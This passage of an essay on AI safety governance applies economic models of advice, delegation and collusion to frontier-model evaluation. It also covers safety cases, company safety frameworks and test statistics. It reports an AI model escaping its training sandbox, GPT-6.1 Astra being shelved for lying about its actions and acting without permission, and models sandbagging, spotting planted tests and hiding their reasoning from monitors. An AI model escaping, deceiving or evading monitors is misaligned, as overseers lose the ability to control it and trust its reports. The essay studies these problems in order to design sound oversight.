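| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Medium | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| High | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

An evaluator who finds a risk of 0.30 now has no reason to exaggerate. An honest "medium" gets her caution of 0.30, only slightly less than she wants, while "high" would get her 0.73. The drawback is that "high" covers more than half the scale, so the decision-maker treats a risk of 0.50 just like a risk of 0.95. He gets the least detail about the most dangerous models, because this evaluator's temptation is to exaggerate upwards. (If she were too keen on release, the pattern would reverse, and the low risks would get the coarsest description.)

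As the disagreement grows, the evaluator can make fewer credible reports. At b = 0.25, even a scale with two bands is impossible because one band would cover the entire scale. No report is then informative, and the decision-maker may as well ignore her.

The evaluator is worse off because of this too. With b at 0.05, her average loss is about 0.018. If she could commit in advance to reporting the exact figure, her loss would fall to 0.0025, because the level of caution would always be only 0.05 below what she wants. Even a very cautious evaluator may therefore welcome a rule that requires her to report the exact figure.

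This is an argument against separating evaluators from commercial decisions. A company that shields its evaluators from commercial pressure but leaves its chief executive exposed to it may widen the gap between what they want, and he will then learn less from advice they can't prove. That doesn't mean evaluators should share his interest in the launch, because the loss in the example is only his, and the public may prefer the evaluator's level of caution. If the evaluator and the chief executive both profited from an early release, they could understand each other perfectly and still be wrong about what is safe.

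The basic model also assumes that the evaluator gets her knowledge without effort. In *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, Pei (2015) lets the adviser choose what to learn and finds that she then passes on everything she learns. But she has little reason to spend a week distinguishing two levels of risk that the decision-maker will treat alike, so information may be missing because nobody collected it. In Pei's model, the adviser can also describe larger recommended actions more precisely, so the vagueness about high risks in the example doesn't hold in general.

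The decision-maker can't always solve the problem by doing his own research. *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2010) shows that a decision-maker's private information may make the expert's reports less informative.

### Letting the evaluator decide

The decision-maker could stop asking for advice and let the evaluator choose the level of caution herself. Her choice would then reflect everything she knows. In the same example, she would always choose 0.05 more caution than he wants, so his loss would be 0.05 squared, or 0.0025. If she only advises him, his expected loss is about 0.016, more than six times as much. With no advice, it is about 0.083.

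Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed that, beyond this example, a decision-maker does better to delegate to a better-informed agent than to ask for her advice, as long as their conflict is not too large relative to his uncertainty. In the example, delegation is best until the conflict, b, reaches about 0.29. Above that, he does better to ignore the evaluator and decide alone.

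The result assumes that the evaluator knows the risk exactly, that her bias is constant, and that the decision-maker knows the size of that bias but has no other relevant knowledge. None of this is quite true at an AI company, where test results are often only a lower bound on what a model can do. The result also requires the decision-maker to give up the decision entirely. Dessein found that keeping a veto typically makes the decision-maker worse off unless the conflict is extreme, probably because an agent who expects a veto starts tailoring her proposals again. Boards and chief executives at AI companies generally keep at least a veto.

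The advantage of delegation also depends on having many possible levels of caution. Suppose the only choice is to release or hold, and the decision-maker acts on the average risk implied by the evaluator's advice. He would release if the risk were below 0.7, and she would release if it were below 0.6. Her advice to hold means the risk is between 0.6 and 1, with an average of 0.8, and her advice to release means an average of 0.3, so he follows her advice in both cases and delegating the decision to her would change nothing. If she objected to every risk above 0.3, however, her advice to hold would imply an average risk of only 0.65, and he would release anyway. Delegation therefore probably matters most for graded questions, such as how long to delay or which customers get access.

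Decision-makers can also get better advice without giving the whole decision away. Lu (2017), in *Coordination-Free Equilibria in Cheap Talk Games*, found that decision-makers with several advisers still don't learn everything, but that consulting advisers with small biases in opposite directions helps. A company might pair a slightly cautious evaluator with a slightly optimistic one.

An intermediary can also increase the information that reaches the decision-maker, but only if the intermediary has the right bias. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* considers a minister who hears a junior official's advice through a senior one. If the senior official's bias is opposite to the junior's, his filtering can make the junior more willing to be frank with him, and for some levels of disagreement the minister does better than by delegating. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which sits between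 the testers and the chief executive, might play this role.

Sharing control may also help. Alonso (2009), in *Strategic control and strategic communication*, found that giving an adviser control over a related activity improves communication if the two activities are complementary (each makes the other more valuable). Monitoring is more useful when more people have access to a model, so an evaluator who runs the monitoring might give franker advice about access. If the activities are substitutes, such as two filters against the same misuse, sharing control makes communication worse.

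### When there is evidence to show

Everything so far assumes that the evaluator can't prove what she says. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with a second family of theories, in which people can withhold information but can't lie about it. These theories often fit test logs and recordings, provided that nobody can forge them.

Suppose a development team has a safety score between 0 and 100 for its model, with every score equally likely, and wants an evaluator to think well of it. The team can keep the score secret but can't change it. If the evaluator took silence to mean an average score of 50, every team with a score above 50 would disclose it. The silent teams would then average 25, so those between 25 and 50 would disclose theirs too. This continues until only a team with a score of zero has nothing to gain by disclosing. Through this process, which economists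 call unravelling, the evaluator learns every score even though disclosure is voluntary.

Milgrom (1981) proved in *Good News and Bad News* that a salesman who can conceal facts about his product but not misstate them does best to disclose everything relevant, because the buyer assumes that anything he withholds is unfavourable. Sanford Grossman made essentially the same argument at about the same time.

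When someone presents no evidence, others should suspect that the facts don't support what that person wants them to believe. If a development team that wants to launch has nothing to show, the evaluator should suspect danger. If a very cautious evaluator has nothing to show, the chief executive should suspect that the model is fairly safe. Because others can draw these inferences from silence, differences in preferences matter much less. An evaluator with b at 0.25, whose claims would convey nothing without evidence, can convey everything she knows if she has the logs. Evidence therefore strengthens the case for separation, because it lets a company make its evaluators independent in outlook without losing their knowledge, as long as the separation doesn't also keep them from the evidence.

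But the listener has to know there is something to disclose. Milgrom pointed out that his buyer can in effect verify the claim "I have reported everything I know", and left open what happens when the buyer can't. Ronald Dye took up that case in 1985. If some people are silent because they have no evidence, those with bad evidence can also stay silent without revealing that they have it.

Suppose there is only a 50% chance that the team in the example ran the test. Silence then looks less bad, because it may mean there was no test, and the team withholds every score below about 41. If the chance is 90%, it still withholds scores below about 24. A reliable record of which tests were run, even without the results, would prevent the team from hiding a low score this way. Apollo Research's right to publish that OpenAI declined to attest to something works similarly, because readers learn that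 information is missing.

Another difficulty is that the decision-maker may be busy. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a few of the facts, and the salesman shows him the most favourable ones. The buyer should then assume that the rest are no better than the worst one he has seen. A chief executive reading a two-page summary from the development team could likewise assume that every omitted result is no better than the weakest one included.

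### Formal and real authority

Someone with the right to decide may still have little control over the decision. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model, a superior and a subordinate each try to find out which project is best. If the superior succeeds, she chooses the project she prefers. If she fails, she does best to approve whatever the subordinate suggests, since he knows more and their interests overlap at least a little.

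Suppose a board committee has time to form its own view of one proposal in five, and management has a well-researched plan nine times in ten. Management then effectively decides 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9), although the committee can overrule it on any proposal. Aghion and Tirole found that superiors more often approve proposals without forming their own view when they have too much to oversee or when a decision is urgent. They also noted that company directors who wait for the documents before getting involved usually have to approve them. This weakens the case for giving a distant committee the power to stop a release while leaving the information with management.

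An uninformed committee still has some power. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an uninformed superior approves the subordinate's project because, on average, it is better for her than no project. If some projects would do real harm and the subordinate can prove which ones, she can withhold approval until he has ruled those out. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee seems to use its power partly in this way when it asks for more information before its final review.

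The same theory predicts that taking the decision away from evaluators reduces their effort to find problems as well as their influence. Suppose that getting her preferred decision is worth 100 to an evaluator, that the chief executive's own investigation succeeds 60% of the time, and that the choice he then makes is worth 50 to her on average. If he has the final say, her research matters only in the 40% of cases in which he has learned nothing, so it is worth 40 to her. If she has the final say, it is worth 70, because she gets 100 by finding the answer and an average of 30 by leaving it to him.

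A chief executive's power to overrule evaluators can make them secretive. An evaluator who shares an early lead helps the chief executive investigate, which makes him more likely to overrule her. In Aghion and Tirole's model, she keeps the lead to herself if she expects to gain more from having her own recommendation approved than from his informed choice. If they want much the same thing, she shares it, and being his subordinate can even make her more willing to do so.

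These effects apply mainly to open-ended work, such as looking for dangers that nobody has thought of. Aghion and Tirole acknowledged that closer scrutiny simply makes people behave better when everyone knows in advance what counts as a violation. Checking whether a team left its monitoring switched on is one such case, so a senior person who supervises the evaluator closely is less likely to discourage her.

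### Rival advocates

A company may get more evidence from two people who disagree than from one who is asked to be fair. Suppose one evaluator looks for reasons both for and against a release, and gets credit only when her findings change the decision. If she finds a serious flaw and then an equally strong reason to think the model is safe, the two cancel out and she appears to have achieved nothing. So once she has found the flaw, she has a reason to stop looking, or to keep quiet about any evidence of safety she finds later.

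In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) used this problem to explain why organisations and courts often give opposing cases to different people. An advocate for release and an advocate for delay each keep searching, because neither risks undermining her own earlier findings. In *The Internal Organization of Government*, Tirole (1993) similarly suggested that specialised ministries, as advocates of particular causes, generate information about rival policies and check one another.

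This favours separation, since the person making the case against a release shouldn't also be responsible for launching it. But it also favours partisanship, and an advocate has reason to hide evidence that hurts her cause. The arrangement therefore works best when each side can find the evidence the other is hiding, which is hard for an evaluator with three colleagues facing a product team of three hundred. It also needs a decision-maker who is reasonably neutral between them, so it works poorly when the decision belongs to a chief executive who has promised investors a launch in June.

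Tirole's paper describes another use of opposed interests. A state-owned company may answer to a fairly lenient technical ministry until it runs a large deficit, when a stricter finance ministry takes over. This threat encourages the company to avoid large deficits. Letting outsiders decide whether to restart a test after an unexplained crash would put similar pressure on an AI company's research team.

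### Collusion between supervisor and supervised

The people being evaluated may also persuade evaluators to stay silent. Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985) analysed organisations in which a supervisor watches an agent and reports to a principal. When the supervisor sees evidence that would hurt the agent, both can gain by hiding it if the agent can offer the supervisor something in return. Tirole argued that such coalitions can considerably reduce supervision and communication within an organisation.

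Evaluators may play down problems even when nobody pays them to. A researcher may overlook a colleague's sloppy test because she will need his help next month, and an outside evaluator may soften a finding because she hopes to work for the company one day. In his 1993 paper on government, Tirole listed the prospect of a private-sector job among the career concerns that motivate officials, and argued that officials can favour an interest group because they know more than the people they answer to. Evaluators can do the same because they know things the decision-maker doesn't, which is also why they are useful.

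The risk of collusion is therefore a reason to separate evaluators' careers and personal loyalties from those of the people whose work they evaluate. It is a weaker reason to keep evaluators off site, because limiting what they see leaves them less to hide but also reduces what they can report. Paying evaluators for bad news would discourage them from withholding it, but would also give them a reason to produce alarming findings whether or not those findings mattered.

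Verifiable evidence reduces the danger of collusion in some settings. In *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies*, Kessler (2000) studied a supervisor who monitors how hard an agent works, and found that the possibility of collusion between them costs the principal nothing extra if the supervisor's report is hard information, meaning that it can be verified.

The supervisor can also agree not to look at all. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes collusion to misrepresent a finding from collusion to stop monitoring before there is anything to find. It shows that the principal can ignore the second kind if supervision is likely to produce information cheaply. Many tests of dangerous capabilities are slow and expensive, so this result may not apply to them. An evaluator who agrees to skip the version of a model that can browse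 the web can still write an accurate report.

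## Writing conditions that someone else can check

An evaluator who has the logs of a test can prove what happened in it, but they show whether the company met a safety condition only if the condition is specific enough to check. If the condition is that monitoring must be "adequate", the board has no standard to compare the logs with, even if the evaluator hands over all of them.

### Contracts with gaps

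Economists have studied this problem in business contracts. A carmaker and its parts supplier can't list everything that might happen over ten years, so their contract will have gaps. In 1986 Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued that when a contract doesn't cover a decision about an asset, the asset's owner gets to make it. They called this power residual rights of control. For example, if the supplier owns the factory and the contract doesn't mention night shifts, the supplier decides whether to run one.

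Hart and John Moore (1988) studied contracts about facts that are observable to both sides but not verifiable in court. In their model, the value and cost of the goods are such facts, because a court sees only whether the goods changed hands and who paid. The court therefore cannot enforce a promise to pay more for better goods. The two sides renegotiate, and because each expects to lose part of the gain from its investment in the bargaining, each invests too little beforehand.

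AI companies own their models and write their own safety frameworks, so they also get to decide what those frameworks leave unclear. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with High cyber capability. Under its Preparedness Framework, that rating seemed to require safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that the requirement applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. It had released the model on that interpretation. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was unambiguous. Gallagher pointed out in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a release.

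Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole replied to the incomplete-contracts literature in 1999. They argued that people who can't describe future events in advance can still write a good contract if they can foresee what the possible outcomes would be worth to them. The contract leaves the details open and sets up a procedure that penalizes lying about them later.

The painter who skipped the primer can illustrate such a procedure. He and the homeowner agree beforehand that, when the job is done, he will say whether he primed the door. If he admits that he didn't, he takes $150 off the bill. If he says he did, she may challenge him, and he must then either guarantee the door for ten years, in return for a $200 fee from her, or forfeit $300. A painter who used primer expects about $50 of repairs, so he takes the guarantee, and she pays the fee plus a $300 penalty for a groundless challenge. A painter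 who skipped it expects about $1,000 of repairs, so he forfeits the $300. Lying therefore costs him $300, compared with $150 for admitting that he skipped the primer. A judge can enforce the agreement by reading what each of them said and chose, without finding out what is under the paint.

An AI company and an evaluator who both know that a test ended early could in principle use a scheme like this. But Philippe Aghion and co-authors showed in 2012 that small doubts about what the other side knows can break it, and the two sides may settle privately once a challenge begins. The bigger difficulty is that often nobody knows whether a model is dangerous, and no forfeit a company could pay would cover the worst outcomes. For most purposes, it is simpler to base the condition on something a third party can see.

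### What someone would have to show

Some conditions describe the state of a system. For example, OpenAI now considers it responsible to train frontier models only without live internet access, and has built network barriers that cut off the entire computing cluster. An engineer with the right permissions can inspect the network for routes to the internet. Her finding is solid, but it covers only the routes she thought to check, on the day she checked them.

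A condition can also require someone to carry out a procedure. In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". A dated record can prove that an evaluation took place, but not that one was due. In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Gallagher, Google first said that the evaluations of the older model still applied, then added that it had run further ones. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggests that the updated mode had already been running on a new model.

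Even when a condition sets a measurable limit, people can disagree about which models it covers. In August 2025 xAI promised not to deploy any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. Nobody disputed the score, but xAI said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, met the condition with a score of 49%, though readers can learn little from a score so close to the limit about how far to trust the model.

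Proving that a model lacks a capability is much harder than proving that it has one. A single working attack can show that a model is able to build one, but a hundred failures may only show that the testers gave it poor instructions. The important part of the wording is therefore who has to prove what. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra because it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, a much easier standard to meet than proving that the model had it.

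Promises about future conduct can't be verified directly in advance. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what should happen when a monitor flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary. The system pages the safety, security and research teams, and if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are "expected to pause the activity". Before an alarm, an evaluator can check that the pager works and that somebody on duty has the authority to stop a run. She can also hold an unannounced drill to see how the teams respond, instead of relying on what they say they would do.

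The last kind of condition is a judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) refers to requirements that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for a case explaining how the company had reduced the risks from models with misaligned goals "to acceptable levels" (quoted in *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans*). An outsider can check who made the judgement, when, and on what evidence, but she would have to make her own judgement to decide whether it was right.

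These kinds are often nested. The judgement that a risk is acceptable usually depends on test scores, which depend on a procedure, which in turn depends on the machines being in the state people assume. Outsiders can most easily check the parts furthest from the harm people care about.

### A licence made of checks

Under the older rules of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a company got permission to build a reactor and then applied separately for permission to run it, so an argument about whether the plant was good enough could begin after the company had spent the money. Under 10 CFR Part 52, which introduced the newer system, a company can get a single licence to build and operate a reactor. That licence lists in advance the checks the finished plant must pass, which the NRC calls inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria (ITAAC).

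Each entry has a promise about the design, a method of checking it, and a result that counts as a pass. For example, the AP1000 reactor has an emergency system that must supply the control room with breathable air for 72 hours. The builders can check this in advance without a 72-hour test. They measure the air flow, which must be between 60 and 70 standard cubic feet per minute, calculate how much air the installed tanks hold, and analyse air samples for quality.

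When the company completes an entry, it sends the NRC a notice explaining how it did so. NRC inspectors examine a sample of the work themselves. Members of the public can ask for a hearing before the plant starts up, but they must show that a particular criterion has not been or will not be met. The company may not load fuel until the NRC finds that all the criteria are met.

Vogtle Unit 3 in Georgia was the first reactor to go through the whole process. The NRC issued its licence in February 2012. The plant had 398 ITAAC, and on 29 July 2022 its operator, Southern Nuclear, notified the NRC that it had completed them all. The NRC made its finding five days later, on 3 August, because the notices had been arriving for years and little was left to dispute. The inspections in between also mattered. In 2021, a special NRC inspection found that builders had not properly separated safety-related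 electrical cables from others, and the company had to correct the work.

ITAAC establish that a plant matches its licensed design. The NRC decides whether the design itself is safe earlier, in a long review based on decades of reactor physics and operating experience. By law, the criteria in the licence must be "necessary and sufficient" for reasonable assurance that the plant meets its licence and the regulations. Nobody can yet say with much confidence which tests would be sufficient for a frontier AI model.

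### Rewriting an AI condition

Parts of an AI condition can still take this form. In September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for training frontier models with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reported that they recommend a live monitoring system "with high recall", meaning that it catches most misaligned actions, and an alert that can automatically pause the affected run before it causes harm. "High" could mean 80% or 99.9%. A version in the nuclear format might look like this, with the numbers invented for illustration:

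| Promise | Check | Passing result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The monitor covers every run in which a model can use tools | On ten days of her choosing, an evaluator compares the cluster's list of running jobs with the monitor's log | No job is missing from the log |
| The monitor detects unauthorised actions | She plants 300 violations, of kinds agreed in advance, among ordinary activity | The monitor flags at least 285 |
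| An alarm stops the run | She times the response to each flagged violation without warning the staff on duty | Every affected run pauses within 30 minutes |

The condition in the top row would have helped most in July. OpenAI had concentrated its monitors on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and wasn't running them on the evaluations behind the Hugging Face attack. Even a very accurate monitor would have made no difference, but comparing two lists would have exposed the gap. Full coverage takes a lot of computing power, however. OpenAI estimates that its new system uses roughly 20% as much as the activity it monitors, so a team in a hurry has a reason to leave something out.

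The middle row is weaker than it looks because the 300 violations are ones that somebody thought of, and a model may find others. The model may also recognise a planted test and behave differently. The nuclear engineers could derive their air flow from how much air people need, but there is no comparable calculation to show that catching 95% of violations is enough. In a run with 10,000 attempted violations, a monitor that catches 95% would miss 500.

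The table also replaces the original's "misaligned" with "unauthorised", which is easier to agree on but can still be hard to judge. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explaining that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was sometimes dishonest about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking the user for permission. Whether a user has authorised something can depend on what she meant by a request such as "sort out my calendar", and logs don't record what she meant.

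A model in training keeps changing, unlike the air tanks at Vogtle, which were the same a month after the test. A monitor that passes on Monday may be monitoring a noticeably more capable model by the end of the week, so a condition of this kind needs an expiry date or a list of changes that require a new test.

### Safety cases

When nobody can agree on a full list of checks, a developer can instead write a safety case, an argument that the system is safe enough, and let others challenge it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that safety-critical industries used safety cases before AI companies did. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes them for decisions about both developing and deploying a model, including internal deployment.

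A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this training run will not reach the internet". The argument breaks it into smaller claims that together would make it true: the sandbox holds, the network has no route out, and staff would notice and stop an escape in time. Each smaller claim needs evidence, perhaps a record of attempted break-outs or the results of a drill. Someone who didn't write the case then challenges it by looking for a missing claim, a weak inference, or evidence that supports less than the author thinks.

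Two recent events at OpenAI show why someone needs to challenge a developer's safety claims. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it had designed its new network controls so that a single compromised workload or service would not by itself give unauthorised access to the internet. On 20 September, a model in training got out through a flaw in the network configuration. It isn't public whether the August controls applied to that training run. If they did, the claim was false. Otherwise, a good challenger would have asked which runs the claim left out.

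*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments into four categories. A developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it even if it tried, or that it is trustworthy enough not to try. For much more powerful systems, a developer might also rely on the advice of other AI systems that have proved credible. The inability argument is the easiest to understand, but it no longer works once a model becomes capable enough. OpenAI could no longer use it for Astra's cyber capabilities after rating them Critical. Anthropic has sketched safety cases for a hypothetical model whose developers can't rule out that it could cause a catastrophe, or that it could deliberately underperform on tests and undermine monitoring. If a model could deliberately underperform, poor test scores no longer show that it is weak.

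Older industries have learned that a safety case can be worthless. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had largely assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for decades, and had treated the work as paperwork. The company that makes a product usually writes its safety case, and usually believes from the start that the product is safe.

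On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Its training guidelines are part of that proposal. OpenAI called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

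Many of the guidelines reported by The Indian Express can be checked. Under these guidelines, companies should review their training data both by hand and with AI agents, keep records of agents' actions in storage that can't be overwritten, and use saved versions of the model in training to attack its sandbox. They should also limit how often a model may recognise that it is being tested before work has to stop. The automated systems that score a model shouldn't see its written reasoning, since a model scored on its reasoning may learn to hide what it is actually thinking. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or public deployment.

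thezvi doubted that all this would be enough but thought it would be far ahead of current practice if OpenAI fully implemented it. By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases as one of its processes. It added that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review its decisions at each stage, with the Safety and Security Committee overseeing them. That leaves it unclear whether every case gets a challenger, and a case that nobody attacks has much the same value as the Nimrod's.

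### What the published frameworks commit companies to

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined how much of this companies have put in writing. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, they scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A promise to do something earned more than a statement that the company "may consider" it. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%.

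Companies scored lowest on the parts that an outside checker needs most. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and several used words like "severe" without saying how to measure them. Almost none described how they would find dangers that weren't already on their lists. Many promised to develop safeguards without specifying them, so an evaluator can't test those safeguards until the company decides what they are.

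These scores rate documents rather than safety, so a careful company that publishes little would do badly, while a careless one with a good drafting team could do well. They also reflect whether a company has a threshold, but not whether the threshold is sensible. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, partly because Google DeepMind used more discretionary phrasing, although two other rankings put Google DeepMind above Meta. G42, an Emirati company, came third. SaferAI, which ran the study and discloses the connection, had helped G42 with its framework.

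The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. A 2026 revision of the study gives this score as 51% in the summary and 54% in the results, because the best combined score for risk analysis, one of the four areas, is 28% in one place and 39% in the other. The higher figures are probably right, since OpenAI alone scored 28% in risk analysis and the best practices of twelve companies combined should score higher than any single company. Either way, a typical company could roughly triple its score by copying what its competitors have already published, so the low scores can't all be due to immature science.

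The same revision notes that Anthropic's 34% belongs to version 2.2 of its policy, which the company has since replaced.

### Conditions written late

A condition protects against commercial pressure only if the company writes it before knowing how it will affect a release. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025, the company released Grok 4, which exceeded those thresholds on cyber tests. The final framework, published in August, omitted them. xAI may have changed its mind after careful thought, but Stelling and colleagues observe that outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has adapted its framework or weakened it unless the company publishes a log of changes with reasons.

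OpenAI was late in a different way, because its framework still had no safeguards standard for Critical models when Astra reached that level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, noted the gap, and the framework was due for an update before any model reached Critical. The coalition Not For Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI had not revised the framework in the 17 months since April 2025, despite promising to review it at least once a year, and described the protections for Astra as improvised at the moment of need. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that on 5 November OpenAI gave the same rating to a second model, GPT-6 Cyber, which it released to a small group of vetted customers.

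OpenAI can argue that it learned things in the summer of 2026 that it couldn't have known in the spring of 2025. In August it announced that it needed an approach extending beyond its existing framework, and it slowed its training while it built one. Some of the new rules are clearly better because they were written later. A standard written in 2025 might well have required monitoring only for the runs that looked most dangerous, which was the mistake that mattered in July. But an evaluator looking at Astra in late August had no earlier standard to judge the safeguards against. She could report what OpenAI had built, and OpenAI could say that this was what it required.

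Promises to stop were once a standard part of frontier AI safety policies. An early edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the policies it compared set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards were insufficient. In February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the company's pledge to pause development when it couldn't meet its safety thresholds.

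Gallagher relays two reasons from inside the company. Jared Kaplan, the chief scientist, said that Anthropic couldn't make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he didn't think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable calls.

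Karnofsky's point matters because a strict condition can damage the evaluation it depends on. If a positive finding would stop the company's main business while its rivals carried on, everybody involved has a reason to hope for a negative one, and it is easy to report that "we found no clear evidence". A milder consequence might get more honest findings. But this is also a reason to have someone the company can't pressure make the finding, and Anthropic removed the consequence instead. Gallagher thinks the policy failed because it bound only Anthropic. She also cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient.

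OpenAI had made a similar exception in 2025. AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reported a clause that lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The reasoning is that holding back does less good when the same danger is already on the market. But if several companies have such a clause, one careless release could lead all of them to loosen their conditions.

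Anthropic, like OpenAI, also has a second set of conditions, written to satisfy the law. Gallagher describes Anthropic's version, the Frontier Compliance Framework, as much thinner than its voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers externally deployed models. It covers internal models only in some cases, for risks that involve a model getting around oversight. An auditor could confirm that a company had fully followed such a document and still learn very little about its most capable unreleased model.

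Conditions can be flexible without letting the company alone decide when to change them. The NRC approved more than a hundred amendments to the Vogtle licence during construction, because even reactors are not built exactly as designed, but Southern Nuclear had to request them and give its reasons publicly. An AI company can usually change its framework without outside approval, though companies differ on who inside may approve exceptions.

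The companies' complaint about competitors would be much weaker if everyone faced the same conditions. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits that would require developers to show they had sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, and it cited the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggested setting common benchmarks using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity is attractive because anyone with access to the model and an agreed set of texts can calculate it. But it measures general ability, so an evaluator could use it to determine when a developer must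 improve its monitoring, but not to check whether the monitoring works.

Someone would still have to write the common rules. thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Gallagher would prefer a system closer to financial accounting, where a separate nonprofit, overseen by a federal regulator, writes the rules that companies report under. A body founded by the three companies would at least stop each of them from rewriting its conditions alone the week before a launch, though they could still agree to relax the conditions.

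## What tests can establish before deployment

Suppose a company sets a condition that outsiders can check. On routine office tasks, its new AI agent must take an unauthorised action less than once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator runs 500 tasks and the agent behaves properly in all of them. This does not show that the agent meets the condition, because an agent that misbehaved once in every 1,000 tasks, ten times the limit, would also complete 500 tasks without a fault about 61% of the time.

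### How many clean trials are enough

If the agent fails at a rate p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Failure rates above about 3/n would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time, so the evaluator can rule them out with 95% confidence. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.) Her 500 trials rule out only rates above about 1 in 167. Ruling out rates above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials, all clean.

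One failure in 30,000 trials would loosen the bound to about 1 in 6,300, and she would need about 47,000 trials in total, with no other failures, to get back to 1 in 10,000. If she fixes the fault, she has to restart the count from zero, because the repaired agent is a different agent.

Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects, and according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that finding no cases of harm doesn't show that a treatment is harmless, and tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked and how many patients they followed. Similar questions are useful for AI tests. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra never took the tempting shortcuts in its simulated exercise. The true rate of shortcuts could still be almost 10% if the exercise was run 30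 times, but is probably below 0.1% if it was run 3,000 times.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied this arithmetic to eight widely used test suites, the largest of which had 2,100 questions. A model that gave a harmful answer once in 100 tries would almost certainly fail that suite, but one that did so once in 10,000 would pass it 81% of the time. Kaur concludes that current suites are adequate for detecting common harms but far too small to detect rare, catastrophic ones.

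Evaluators can easily run thirty thousand automated questions, but not thirty thousand long tasks that an expert has to read through. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology capabilities, had four business days with Astra before its release. According to the voluntary standard that SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

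Evaluators can sometimes estimate the risk of rare behaviors with fewer trials. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures how likely each prompt is to produce a bad answer, instead of only recording whether it did. The method measures how the highest of these probabilities rises as the sample grows to 1,000 prompts, then projects that trend to 100,000. The projection is useful only if the trend continues and real prompts resemble the test prompts.

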